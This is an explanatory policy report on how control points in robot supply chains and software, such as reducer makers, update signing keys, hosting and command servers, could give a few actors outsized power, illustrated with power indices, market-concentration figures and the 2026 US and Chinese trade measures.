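# How control over robot production and software could give a few actors outsized power

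## Why control over robots can give a few people outsized power

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles things under computer control. Factories have used robotic arms for decades. Newer kinds roll through warehouses, fly, or walk on two or four legs. Most robots depend on other companies. They contain precision parts that only a small number of firms make, and many need software updates, rented servers and a network connection to keep working as their buyers expect.

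A person or small group that controls a step on which thousands of robots rely can affect all of them with one decision, without owning any robots or employing many people. This report uses the term "control point" for a place in the making or running of robots from which one party can stop, watch, change or command many machines. That party may be a company, a government, or an intruder with a stolen password. It could gain better contract terms, influence over another country's policy, or even control of a state by force if robots come to do the work of soldiers and police. The last possibility is a forecast, as nobody has yet used a fleet of robots to take over a government.

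### One robot, from parts to command

Suppose a logistics firm buys a humanoid robot to lift boxes in a warehouse. Each of the robot's major joints contains a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. A reducer maker can refuse an order, and its government can deny it an export licence. The robot already in the warehouse would keep working, but either decision would delay the firm's next robot and, eventually, repairs to this one.

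The manufacturer assembles the parts, picks its customers and installs the first software. It often also decides whose software the robot will accept later, a decision buyers rarely see. Usually, it stores one of two matched numbers in the robot and keeps the other, called the signing key, secret. The robot then accepts only software marked using that key. Whoever holds the key can therefore change the robot's software years after the sale, while an owner without it may be unable to do so even after opening up the robot.

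Governments can restrict which robots reach buyers. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, a register of equipment that US authorities consider an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), the rule covers robots made in any foreign country, including humanoids and four-legged robots. New models now need special approval, but models already authorised keep their authorisation. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) that the FCC can act only after a finding by Congress, a national security agency or an interagency body of the executive branch. Beijing saw the decision as protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots,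 targeting China over national security* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a state can use the same power both for security and to benefit its own industry.

Once a robot is at work, its software developer can send it new software over a network, which is called an over-the-air update. The developer may be the manufacturer or a separate company that supplies the AI. A regulator can also restrict these updates. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the FCC paired its July decision with a waiver that lets already authorised robots keep receiving updates until 1 January 2029 if the updates mitigate harm to consumers. An American warehouse that uses foreign robots therefore depends on the developer to write updates and on the regulator to allow them.

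Part of the robot's computing may happen in another building or country. If the software that recognises boxes runs on rented servers, the hosting company can suspend the account, and a court or ministry with authority over that company can order it to do so. A mobile carrier or satellite firm may carry the messages between the robot and the servers, and can block them.

The command comes last. The warehouse manager taps a tablet to start the shift, but the instruction often passes through a server that belongs to the operator, the party that runs the servers and software a fleet depends on. A fleet is a set of robots that share an operator, an update system or a command service. The operator's staff, or a thief who has their credentials, can send instructions through the same server.

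Many robots lack some of these layers. A welding arm in a car plant may be controlled from a cabinet beside it and never connect to the internet. Someone standing next to a robot can also usually switch it off or remove its battery, whatever a distant operator wants, though this safeguard is much weaker when there are ten thousand robots in four hundred buildings.

### Withholding, observing, altering and commanding

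The parties along this chain hold different powers. Some can only withhold something robots need, such as a gearbox, an update or a server. Others can observe what the robots record, alter how they behave, or command them to carry out particular tasks. Each of these powers affects more robots when many of them share one control point.

Withholding something does more harm the harder it is to replace. A chokepoint is a control point for which users have no adequate substitute in the time that matters, so whether something is a chokepoint depends heavily on how long users can go without it. A gearbox supplier may be a chokepoint for a manufacturer with two weeks of stock and a nuisance for one with a year's. The harm is greater when many users depend on the same control point, because they all look for a substitute at once. A warehouse that loses its robots can borrow some from a neighbour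 or hire temporary staff, but if every warehouse in the region loses them on the same day, the neighbours have none to lend and the agencies run out of people.

Robot operators can gain power by combining what many robots observe. One robot's cameras show only one building, but an operator that receives data from thousands of sites can see which factories have added a night shift, or search for one face across all of them. The robots keep working normally while they collect this data, so the people being watched may never find out. According to Conventus Law, the FCC said it was worried that connected robots might collect sensitive data, help foreign intelligence services, or be vulnerable to remote manipulation.

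Writing a software change takes about as much work for ten robots as for a hundred thousand. Whoever writes it can also limit it to certain places, dates or serial numbers. Mistakes spread the same way, and if every robot in a fleet installs a faulty update, no unaffected robots remain to fill in.

A leader who directs ten thousand people needs supervisors, any of whom can delay, misunderstand or refuse an order, or call a journalist. With a command service, the leader can send an order to ten thousand robots without supervisors. How much power this gives the leader depends on what the robots can do, and robots that can only vacuum floors would provide very little force.

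Different actors often hold these powers. The reducer maker can only withhold its parts. A hosting company can withhold its service and perhaps observe the robots, but without the signing key it may be unable to change what they run. The keyholder is in the strongest position because it can use an update to add the powers it lacks, through a hidden camera feed, a remote stop, or a new channel for commands.

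The US government has made much the same argument about power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Many inverters connect to the internet. Morgan Lewis reports that the interagency body concluded connected inverters could be disabled remotely, used to collect data or exploited in cyberattacks, with further risks at scale. The finding attached to the FCC's public notice (2026) describes vulnerabilities from remote connectivity that "compound". Switching off one inverter would leave a household without solar power for a while, but switching off a very large number in the same second could upset the balance between supply and demand on which a whole grid depends. The government's concern about both inverters and robots is so far precautionary. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*,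 published by Security Affairs, notes that the FCC named no confirmed campaign against machines in use and relied on earlier security research and supply-chain concerns.

### Why market share is a poor measure of power

The humanoid robot business is already concentrated by sales, the measure that industry reports usually use to rank companies. The Chinese firm AgiBot shipped about 35% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that AgiBot and its rival Unitree together hold about three-quarters of the market. But sales figures don't show who could stop or redirect the robots. A firm with 35% of sales has little power over customers who can buy an equivalent machine next week, while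 a firm that makes no robots may have a lot of power over everyone if it signs every software update.

Students of voting have long known a version of this problem. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) explains that a member's voting power depends on how all the other votes are distributed as well as on its own share. If one member holds 51 of 100 votes under majority rule, it decides everything and the other 49 votes have no effect. People were therefore mistaken when, as often happened in the early 2000s, they described the United States' roughly 18 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund as 18 percent of the voting power.

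The best-known way to measure this power comes from Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If the parties join a group one at a time, each possible order has exactly one pivotal party, whose arrival turns a group that cannot act into one that can. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Riker, in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), described it as the chance of being the last member to join a coalition that is just big enough to win.

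Now apply this to robots. Suppose that a fleet needs the consent of one keyholder, K, who signs the updates, and hardware from any one of three manufacturers, A, B and C. Four parties can arrive in 4! = 24 orders. If K comes second, third or fourth, at least one manufacturer is already present and K's arrival completes the coalition. K comes first in 3! = 6 of the orders, so K is pivotal in the other 18, and

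K's index = 18/24 = 3/4.

In the six orders that begin with K, the manufacturer who comes second completes the coalition. Each manufacturer takes that place in two of them, so

each manufacturer's index = 2/24 = 1/12.

The four scores add up to 1, and they don't depend on market share. Manufacturer A could sell 80% of the robots and would still score 1/12, as long as B or C could supply the fleet instead. The keyholder sells no robots but scores nine times as high as any manufacturer.

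Next, add a second keyholder whose signature the same robots accept just as readily. There are now five parties and 5! = 120 orders. The fleet can run once one party of each kind is present, so the pivotal party is always the first to arrive of whichever kind did not come first. A manufacturer opens the order in 3/5 of the cases, or 72, and then a keyholder must be pivotal. The two keyholders share these equally, with 36 each:

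each keyholder's index = 36/120 = 3/10.

A keyholder opens the order in the remaining 48 cases, which the three manufacturers divide among themselves, 16 each:

each manufacturer's index = 16/120 = 2/15.

Adding one substitute keyholder cuts the original keyholder's score from 0.75 to 0.30. But if there is only one keyholder, its score rises with the number of manufacturers. With *m* manufacturers, it scores *m*/(*m* + 1), because it is pivotal unless it comes first, so ten competing manufacturers would raise its score to 10/11. On this measure, a government that broke up the robot makers but left one signing key in place would make the keyholder stronger.

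The score depends on whether the second keyholder really is interchangeable with the first. If one company owns both, or one government can give orders to both, they count as a single party and the score goes back to 3/4.

Suppose instead that each update needs both signatures. The two keyholders then score 9/20 each, together nine-tenths of the total, and the manufacturers fall to 1/30 each. Shapley and Shubik explain in a note to their paper that when every part of a system has to approve, making it easier to block a measure in one part increases that part's share of the power. For present purposes, this is a serious gap in the index, because requiring two signatures makes it easier for either keyholder to stop an update but harder for either to slip in a malicious one. Someone who fears sabotage would welcome the arrangement, yet the keyholders' score rises as though it were more dangerous.

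The index also treats all orders of arrival as equally likely, although some of these parties are allies and others would never cooperate. It ignores how long things take, so a substitute that takes three years to build counts the same as one that is ready tomorrow. It doesn't cover observation, since watching a fleet requires nobody's consent. It also omits the law, the downsides of using a power and the fear of retaliation. Because the scores always add up to 1, they describe how power is divided but not how much power there is, so a keyholder for fifty toy robots also scores 3/4.

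The Shapley-Shubik index may also be the wrong index to use here. It grew out of a theory of how winners bargain over a prize, and stopping a fleet is not a prize the parties can divide. A rival, the Banzhaf index, counts the combinations of other parties in which one party's consent changes the outcome. Leech computed both indices for large shareholders in British companies and compared the results with independent evidence about which shareholders were in control. The Shapley-Shubik scores matched that evidence poorly, while Leech found no reason to reject the Banzhaf scores.

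The choice of method matters little for the robot fleet. The keyholder's consent is decisive in seven of the eight combinations of manufacturers, all except the one with no manufacturers. Each manufacturer's consent is decisive in one of the eight combinations of the other parties. With a second keyholder, the shares become 7/16 for each keyholder and 3/16 for each manufacturer. Both methods give a sole keyholder far more power than any manufacturer, and both show that power falling steeply once a second keyholder exists. This ordering is useful, but the exact fractions are not real-world measurements.

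### Trade dependence and network hubs

The idea that dependence gives power to whoever can end it long predates robots. In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman applied it to foreign trade, with Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe as a leading case. Trade makes both countries richer, he argued, but either can threaten to break it off, and the threat weighs more on the country that would find the loss harder to bear. That depends on how much each country gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find other partners, and how many people at home have built their livelihoods around it. A flow of goods that is tiny for a large economy may be half the exports of a small one. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He distinguished it from a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to strengthen itself for a conflict. Barry Eichengreen,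 in a column on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

Hirschman's argument applies fairly directly to robots. A country that staffs its warehouses with foreign robots gains from them, and the supplier could threaten to take that gain away. Local dealers and repair firms would have reason to lobby their own government on the supplier's behalf. Hirschman also devised an index of how far a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners, a forerunner of the measure that competition regulators now apply to markets. His index measured concentration from the dependent country's side, which a ranking of robot makers by global sales does not show.

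Hirschman thought mostly about pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Large networks tend to grow hubs, points with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can use it against others by collecting the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or by shutting an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

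Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace money going to terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts in a review of a later book, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. In the book's introduction, Drezner (2020) describes the general condition as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

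Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has legal authority over the company that runs the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. In their account, the United States could compel internet companies to hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off. Similarly, a robot company's home government may be able to demand footage from the robots' cameras under existing law but have no legal means of ordering the company to disable robots abroad.

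The chokepoint effect corresponds to withholding and the panopticon effect to observing. Robots go beyond the older cases because whoever controls them can also alter or command them. A bank shut out of SWIFT loses a service, but an adversary who commands a warehouse's robots can use them to act inside the warehouse.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading theorists of interdependence, gave hubs less weight. They held that networks usually have several hubs, that dependence tends to run both ways, and that imbalances even out as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman answer that the imbalances last. For robots, the answer probably differs from layer to layer. A manufacturer that cuts off a customer loses revenue and frightens its other customers into looking for new suppliers, and they can switch with their next order. But a new supplier doesn't help with the robots they already own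 if those machines accept only software signed by one company. That company's advantage may last as long as the hardware.

### How the subject reached AI governance

Writers on how AI should be governed have also raised this concern. The research organisation Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the people in charge of a very capable AI might use it to take power for themselves, and that the result could be hard to reverse. It said this could happen even if developers kept the AI from pursuing goals of its own, the danger that many who expected AI far more capable than people had treated as decisive. Forethought's proposed remedies included spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which amounts to treating them as control points. A month later, its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) added that robots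 might replace the soldiers and workers on whom even dictators depend. That argument assumes AI much more advanced than anything available in 2025, whereas Hirschman's and Farrell and Newman's arguments require only dependence.

The world still has few humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Counts for the first half of 2026 are higher but vary. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews. IDC counted close to 25,000, with China accounting for roughly 78%, according to Gasgoo.

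Command over every current humanoid robot would give someone little power today. Even the highest count is no more than the number of soldiers in two or three army divisions, and according to Denain and Rivière, most current humanoids can do little useful work and are bought for research or marketing. Robots on wheels are far more numerous, with about 33 million made in 2025, but most are vacuum cleaners, which would mainly give an operator a view into people's homes.

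## Who controls robot factories and parts

In 2025, factories made far more of every other kind of robot than humanoids, though humanoids attract most of the political attention. Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output for five types of robot. They also give each type's doubling time, or how long its yearly output takes to double, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
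|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

Humanoid output is doubling fastest, but Denain and Rivière doubt the trend is reliable because it starts from such a small base. They trust the quadruped trend more, because customers already buy four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Unitree has about 40% of that market. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

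Chinese companies also lead in the two largest categories. DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones, and Roborock and Ecovacs are among the biggest sellers of robot vacuums. Robotic arms are an older business, and the leading firms come from more countries. They include Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan and KUKA, a German firm owned by China's Midea. China exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.675 billion) of robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to customs data reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

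### National shares and company shares

Analysts agree that China is far ahead in humanoids but disagree on how far. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026), a July report produced with the Associated Press, put China's market share at roughly 85%. Fortune (2026) cites the same figure for 2025 from the bank Barclays. IDC (2026) credits Chinese vendors with 95% of 2025 shipments, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives that share for the first half of 2026. IDC also gives a lower figure of 78% for the same half-year, but this probably counts robots sold in China, whoever made them. American companies ship far fewer humanoids. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to data from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune.

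China has more than 200 humanoid makers, according to an El País count cited in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). AgiBot, the largest, shipped fewer than three in ten of the world's humanoids between July and September 2026. The Chinese government can restrict exports from all of these companies, while AgiBot's managers can withhold only their own company's robots.

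The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the regulators' measure that grew out of Hirschman's trade index, turns a list of market shares into one number. To compute it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because market shares are squared, one firm with 40% of a market adds twice as much to the score as two firms with 20% each add together.

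Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the shares of the five biggest makers in the first half of the year. AgiBot's exact share, 43.1%, comes from Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reproduces Counterpoint's shares for the third quarter. The smaller firms' shares are missing, but none can be larger than the fifth-placed firm's, which limits how much they can add.

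| Maker | First half of 2026, % | Squared | Third quarter of 2026, % | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43.1 | 1,858 | 28.8 | 829 |
| Unitree | 31 | 961 | 26.1 | 681 |
| UBTech | 4.4 | 19 | 19.8 | 392 |
| Galbot | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Leju | 2.9 | 8 | among the others | |
| Booster | among the others | | 5.3 | 28 |
| All others | 13.6 | 0 to 38 | 15.0 | 0 to 75 |
| **HHI** | | **2,871 to 2,909** | | **1,956 to 2,031** |

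Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800, and humanoids passed that mark in both periods. But the index fell by almost a third in a single quarter, partly because of growth at UBTech, a Shenzhen company that sells to car and electronics factories. World shipments exceeded 16,000 in the third quarter, taking the year's total past 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). UBTech's 19.8% share of that quarter comes to roughly 3,200 robots, compared with about a thousand in the whole first half. AgiBot is less able to threaten its customers when a competitor can grow this fast.

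The index also depends on the accuracy of the market shares used to calculate it. IDC estimated AgiBot's first-half share at about 35%, and using that figure instead of 43.1% would lower AgiBot's contribution to the index by more than 600 points.

The HHI is much higher if we count all Chinese firms as a single supplier with 85% of the market. It is then at least 85² = 7,225, and would reach 7,450 if one foreign firm held the rest. The first calculation is suited to assessing a threat from a company, and this one to assessing a threat from Beijing, since a customer who switches from AgiBot to Unitree would still need Chinese permission to import the robots.

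Some of the 200 makers will probably disappear. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, and GGII, an analytics firm, forecasts that at least 15% of these makers will fail or be acquired within three years. If these are small firms, the index will hardly change, because a company with 0.1% of the market adds only a hundredth of a point.

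### Which part runs out first

A robot maker needs every part on its list, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose that the world makes Sᵢ units of part i each year and that each robot needs nᵢ of them. Then

maximum yearly output = the smallest value of Sᵢ / nᵢ over all the parts.

Denain and Rivière worked this out for humanoids, and reducers came out as the scarcest part. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and a humanoid needs six. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and a humanoid needs four:

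3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids.

Because the two limits coincide, doubling the supply of only one type would not raise output. Doubling both would raise the limit to a million humanoids a year, when a third type, the compact strain wave reducer for wrists and fingers, would also run out. At 1.25 million, the industry would use up the supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position. Most other parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

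These ceilings assume that humanoid makers could buy the whole world's supply, but other machines need reducers too. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that a quadruped uses about four planetary reducers, so building 250,000 quadrupeds would take a million of them and leave enough for only 333,000 humanoids. More elaborate hands could also lower the ceiling. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if much of the industry copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands.

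Humanoid production is still far below the limit set by the supply of reducers. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Those robots need about 300,000 planetary and 200,000 cycloidal reducers, a tenth of the world's supply of each. If one supplier refused to serve humanoid makers today, they could probably buy from another by outbidding one of its other customers. This would be much harder near the limit, where every reducer already has a buyer and humanoid makers would have to wait for someone to build more capacity.

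How soon that point arrives depends on how fast robot production grows. Going from 50,000 humanoids a year to 500,000 takes a little over three doublings. That would take about 20 months at the recent pace of one doubling every six months, or 30 months if each takes nine. Reducer makers would also expand during that time. Japanese companies are the established producers, and Denain and Rivière describe Chinese challengers that accept lower margins and invest aggressively. These challengers are also in the same industrial clusters as the robot makers, so they can revise a design much faster.

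### Magnets and computing chips

Most robot motors contain strong permanent magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to refine. In 2024 China refined about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and made an even larger share of the magnets. China controls this supply much more tightly than anyone controls reducers, and it has already used that control. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Elon Musk said that month that the rule had affected production of Optimus, and in May a magnet shortage led Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

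Supplier shares are harder to establish for robots' computing chips, because one robot may carry chips from several companies. The most prominent supplier is the American firm Nvidia, which relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its most advanced chips. Many humanoid makers, including Unitree in research versions of its G1, use Nvidia's Jetson computers for the heavier AI work. The United States could try to withhold these computers from Chinese robot makers. But Chinese designers such as Horizon Robotics already sell alternatives, so a cut-off might reduce the robots' performance and force redesigns without stopping production.

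### How fast supply could grow

The supply of most parts can grow, so a chokepoint lasts only as long as it takes someone to build more capacity. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial car production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money and demand, a robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build, rather than the more usual 10 to 12, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford refitted its factory in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

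Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, equivalent to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. That operating workforce is small for a product meant to replace human labour on a large scale, and most of the jobs would need no advanced skills.

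Reducer output can expand too. Manufacturers need micrometre precision, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre precision of chipmaking, and they don't need clean rooms. Based on current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière think it's reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could rise 10 to 30 times.

They then estimate how many robots the world could make if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand exploded. These are yearly rates of production by the end of 2030:

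| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving humanoid makers only about two years of full production. Drone makers could respond sooner. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones began in improvised workshops and now contribute to world output of more than 2 million a year.

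Denain and Rivière compared these figures with past emergencies. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. In the most comparable cases, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.2. Applying that range to humanoids gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, more than the factories and reducers seem able to support. Money doesn't remove every delay, either, as even with wartime funding the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

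All these ranges assume people do the work, so robots that help build robots would shorten the timetable. They also depend on a breakthrough in what robots can do. Ordinary market forecasts are far lower. IDC expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Fortune reports that Omdia expects more than a million advanced robots a year by the early 2030s. IDC's figure is almost exactly what today's supply of reducers could support, so reducers are likely to become a serious global chokepoint only if demand grows much faster than IDC expects.

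### The American import ban

Governments have acted before any shortage. The United States used its position as a large market when the FCC put foreign-made mobile robots on its Covered List in July 2026, two months before a planned visit by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The ban depends on where a robot is made, so it covers an American company that builds its robots abroad but might not cover a Chinese company with a factory in Ohio.

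K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A robot is covered if it

- moves over the ground or navigates, at a distance from a human operator, using commands or sensor data;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), together with any docking station;
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more, a speed that almost any Wi-Fi link exceeds; and
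- runs on software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command, even if that software is on a distant server.

This includes humanoids and quadrupeds, as well as robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It excludes fixed industrial arms, connected cars, underwater vehicles, medical robots and drones, though the FCC had already listed drones separately in December 2025.

The FCC was worried about spying and remote manipulation. The White House's interagency body added another reason for the ban, which was that a break in the supply of foreign robots could disrupt the US economy and national security. It also cited security flaws in robots already on sale, one of which exposed thousands of home robots to strangers. A parallel ban on foreign power inverters took effect the same day. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that on 20 August, after a second finding, the FCC revised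 its definition of an inverter, narrowing it in some respects.

Producers can avoid the ban in two ways. The Department of War can approve a particular robot or class of robots, which is meant to help companies while they move production to the United States. A robot also counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total value, rising to 70% in 2029. Companies and laboratories can also import up to 4,000 units of a model for research and testing, though the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40. The ban does not affect purchases by federal agencies. These terms lend some support to Beijing's complaint about protectionism, because a domestic-content rule does more to create American factories than to make software secure.

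### China's export licences

China announced its own restrictions on 30 November 2026, and they take effect on 29 December. The official text, printed in Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), is Announcement No. 63 from the Ministry of Commerce and the customs authority. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of these thresholds:

| Property | Walking robots | Robots with wheels on their legs |
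|---|---|---|
| Loaded weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communications | radio or satellite | radio or satellite |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
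| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Some of the licensing thresholds are low. A robot dog that can climb onto a 30 cm ledge needs a licence even if it is light and slow. But robots with one or two legs are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled machine, so the hardware rule does not cover most humanoids.

Licences are also required for some "integrated joints", which combine a motor, reducer, encoder and drive in one unit. The requirement applies only to joints that are specially designed for a controlled robot, deliver more than 200 newton-metres of torque (turning force), and exceed 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their own weight. The announcement does not cover reducers sold on their own.

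The software and technology rules go further, because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training AI models, and platforms that share work between the robot and remote servers. They also cover know-how for dexterous hands, navigation and coordinating groups of robots, with an exemption for motion control in basic research. The announcement does not mention over-the-air updates. If the ministry treats sending a new version of a robot's operating system abroad as an export, it will gain some control over humanoids that Chinese firms have already sold.

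Customs officers will also have some discretion. An exporter whose robot falls just short of a threshold must declare its specifications, and officers can hold the shipment while they have doubts about the declaration.

According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls will help China meet its non-proliferation obligations. The spokesperson also promised to approve licence applications that meet the requirements. Investors were still worried, and Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026). The effect of the controls will depend on how many licences the ministry refuses and how long it takes to process the rest.

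### How well the leverage works

The American ban probably does little harm to Chinese humanoid makers for now. The Chinese industry alliance that counted over 30,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 suggests that nearly all of them stayed in China, according to ChinaTechNews. Existing models such as Unitree's G1 can also still go on sale in the United States. Listings can do more damage where exports matter more. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after DJI's listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. China also tightened its own controls on drone-related exports to the United States on 5 August 2026, a week after the robot ban, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

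American developers may have more to lose from the import ban. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) warns that they rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop the AI that runs robots. Alden, who defends the ban in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, concedes this. Alden says that Unitree's humanoids are the only ones on the market with an open development platform, and that American researchers and start-ups overwhelmingly use them.

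Alden nevertheless thinks the ban will produce an American competitor. Alden argues that no company could sensibly invest in a cheap, open American robot while it had to compete with subsidised Chinese production and Shenzhen's dense network of suppliers. On this view, a protected market makes the investment worthwhile, and acting now is cheaper than replacing millions of foreign robots later.

Parts are the weak point in American robot production. A company can convert an assembly plant in under a year, but the 65% rule also requires American-made components, and Alden concedes that the rule may be very hard to meet in the short run. Alden proposes that the Department of War approve robots assembled in the United States from allied countries' components while a domestic industry develops. The FCC has already given Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The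 FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

The protected market may also be smaller than it looks. Alden says most American demand for foreign humanoids comes from researchers, who can still import up to 4,000 of each new model. An "American Unitree" would compete with the original for most of its potential customers unless the FCC lowers the limit to 40, as Alden recommends. The lower limit would increase demand for an American robot but harm research that currently depends on Chinese ones.

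China's controls could help the same American companies. A robot maker that fears being refused a licence has a reason to pay more for a joint from a domestic or allied supplier, even if the ministry never refuses anyone. But there are very few orders for that supplier today. If firms outside China made 15% of the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025, they needed about 24,000 planetary and cycloidal reducers, or half a percent of world output. Japanese suppliers could presumably supply that many, so China has little leverage over these firms through reducers, but such small demand also gives suppliers little reason to build a new factory.

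Denain and Rivière find that reducer output can grow quickly worldwide, but this is less reassuring for buyers outside China because Chinese manufacturers are driving much of the change. If those manufacturers supply most of the new capacity, the world will be able to produce more reducers, but buyers elsewhere will become more dependent on China.

Most users could also cope without new humanoids for a while. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, performances, data production and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments, according to Counterpoint Research, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses and logistics for 5%. A theme park loses very little if it can't buy more robots. By Hirschman's reasoning, a threat to cut off supply will be more powerful once factories and warehouses rely on these machines.

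The rare-earth trade shows the longer-term effects of a dominant supplier cutting buyers off. In 2010, during a dispute over a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol ships, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan for about two months. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australia-based producer, and over the next decade or so reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. The cut-off created a rival, but China still made more than 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets in 2024.

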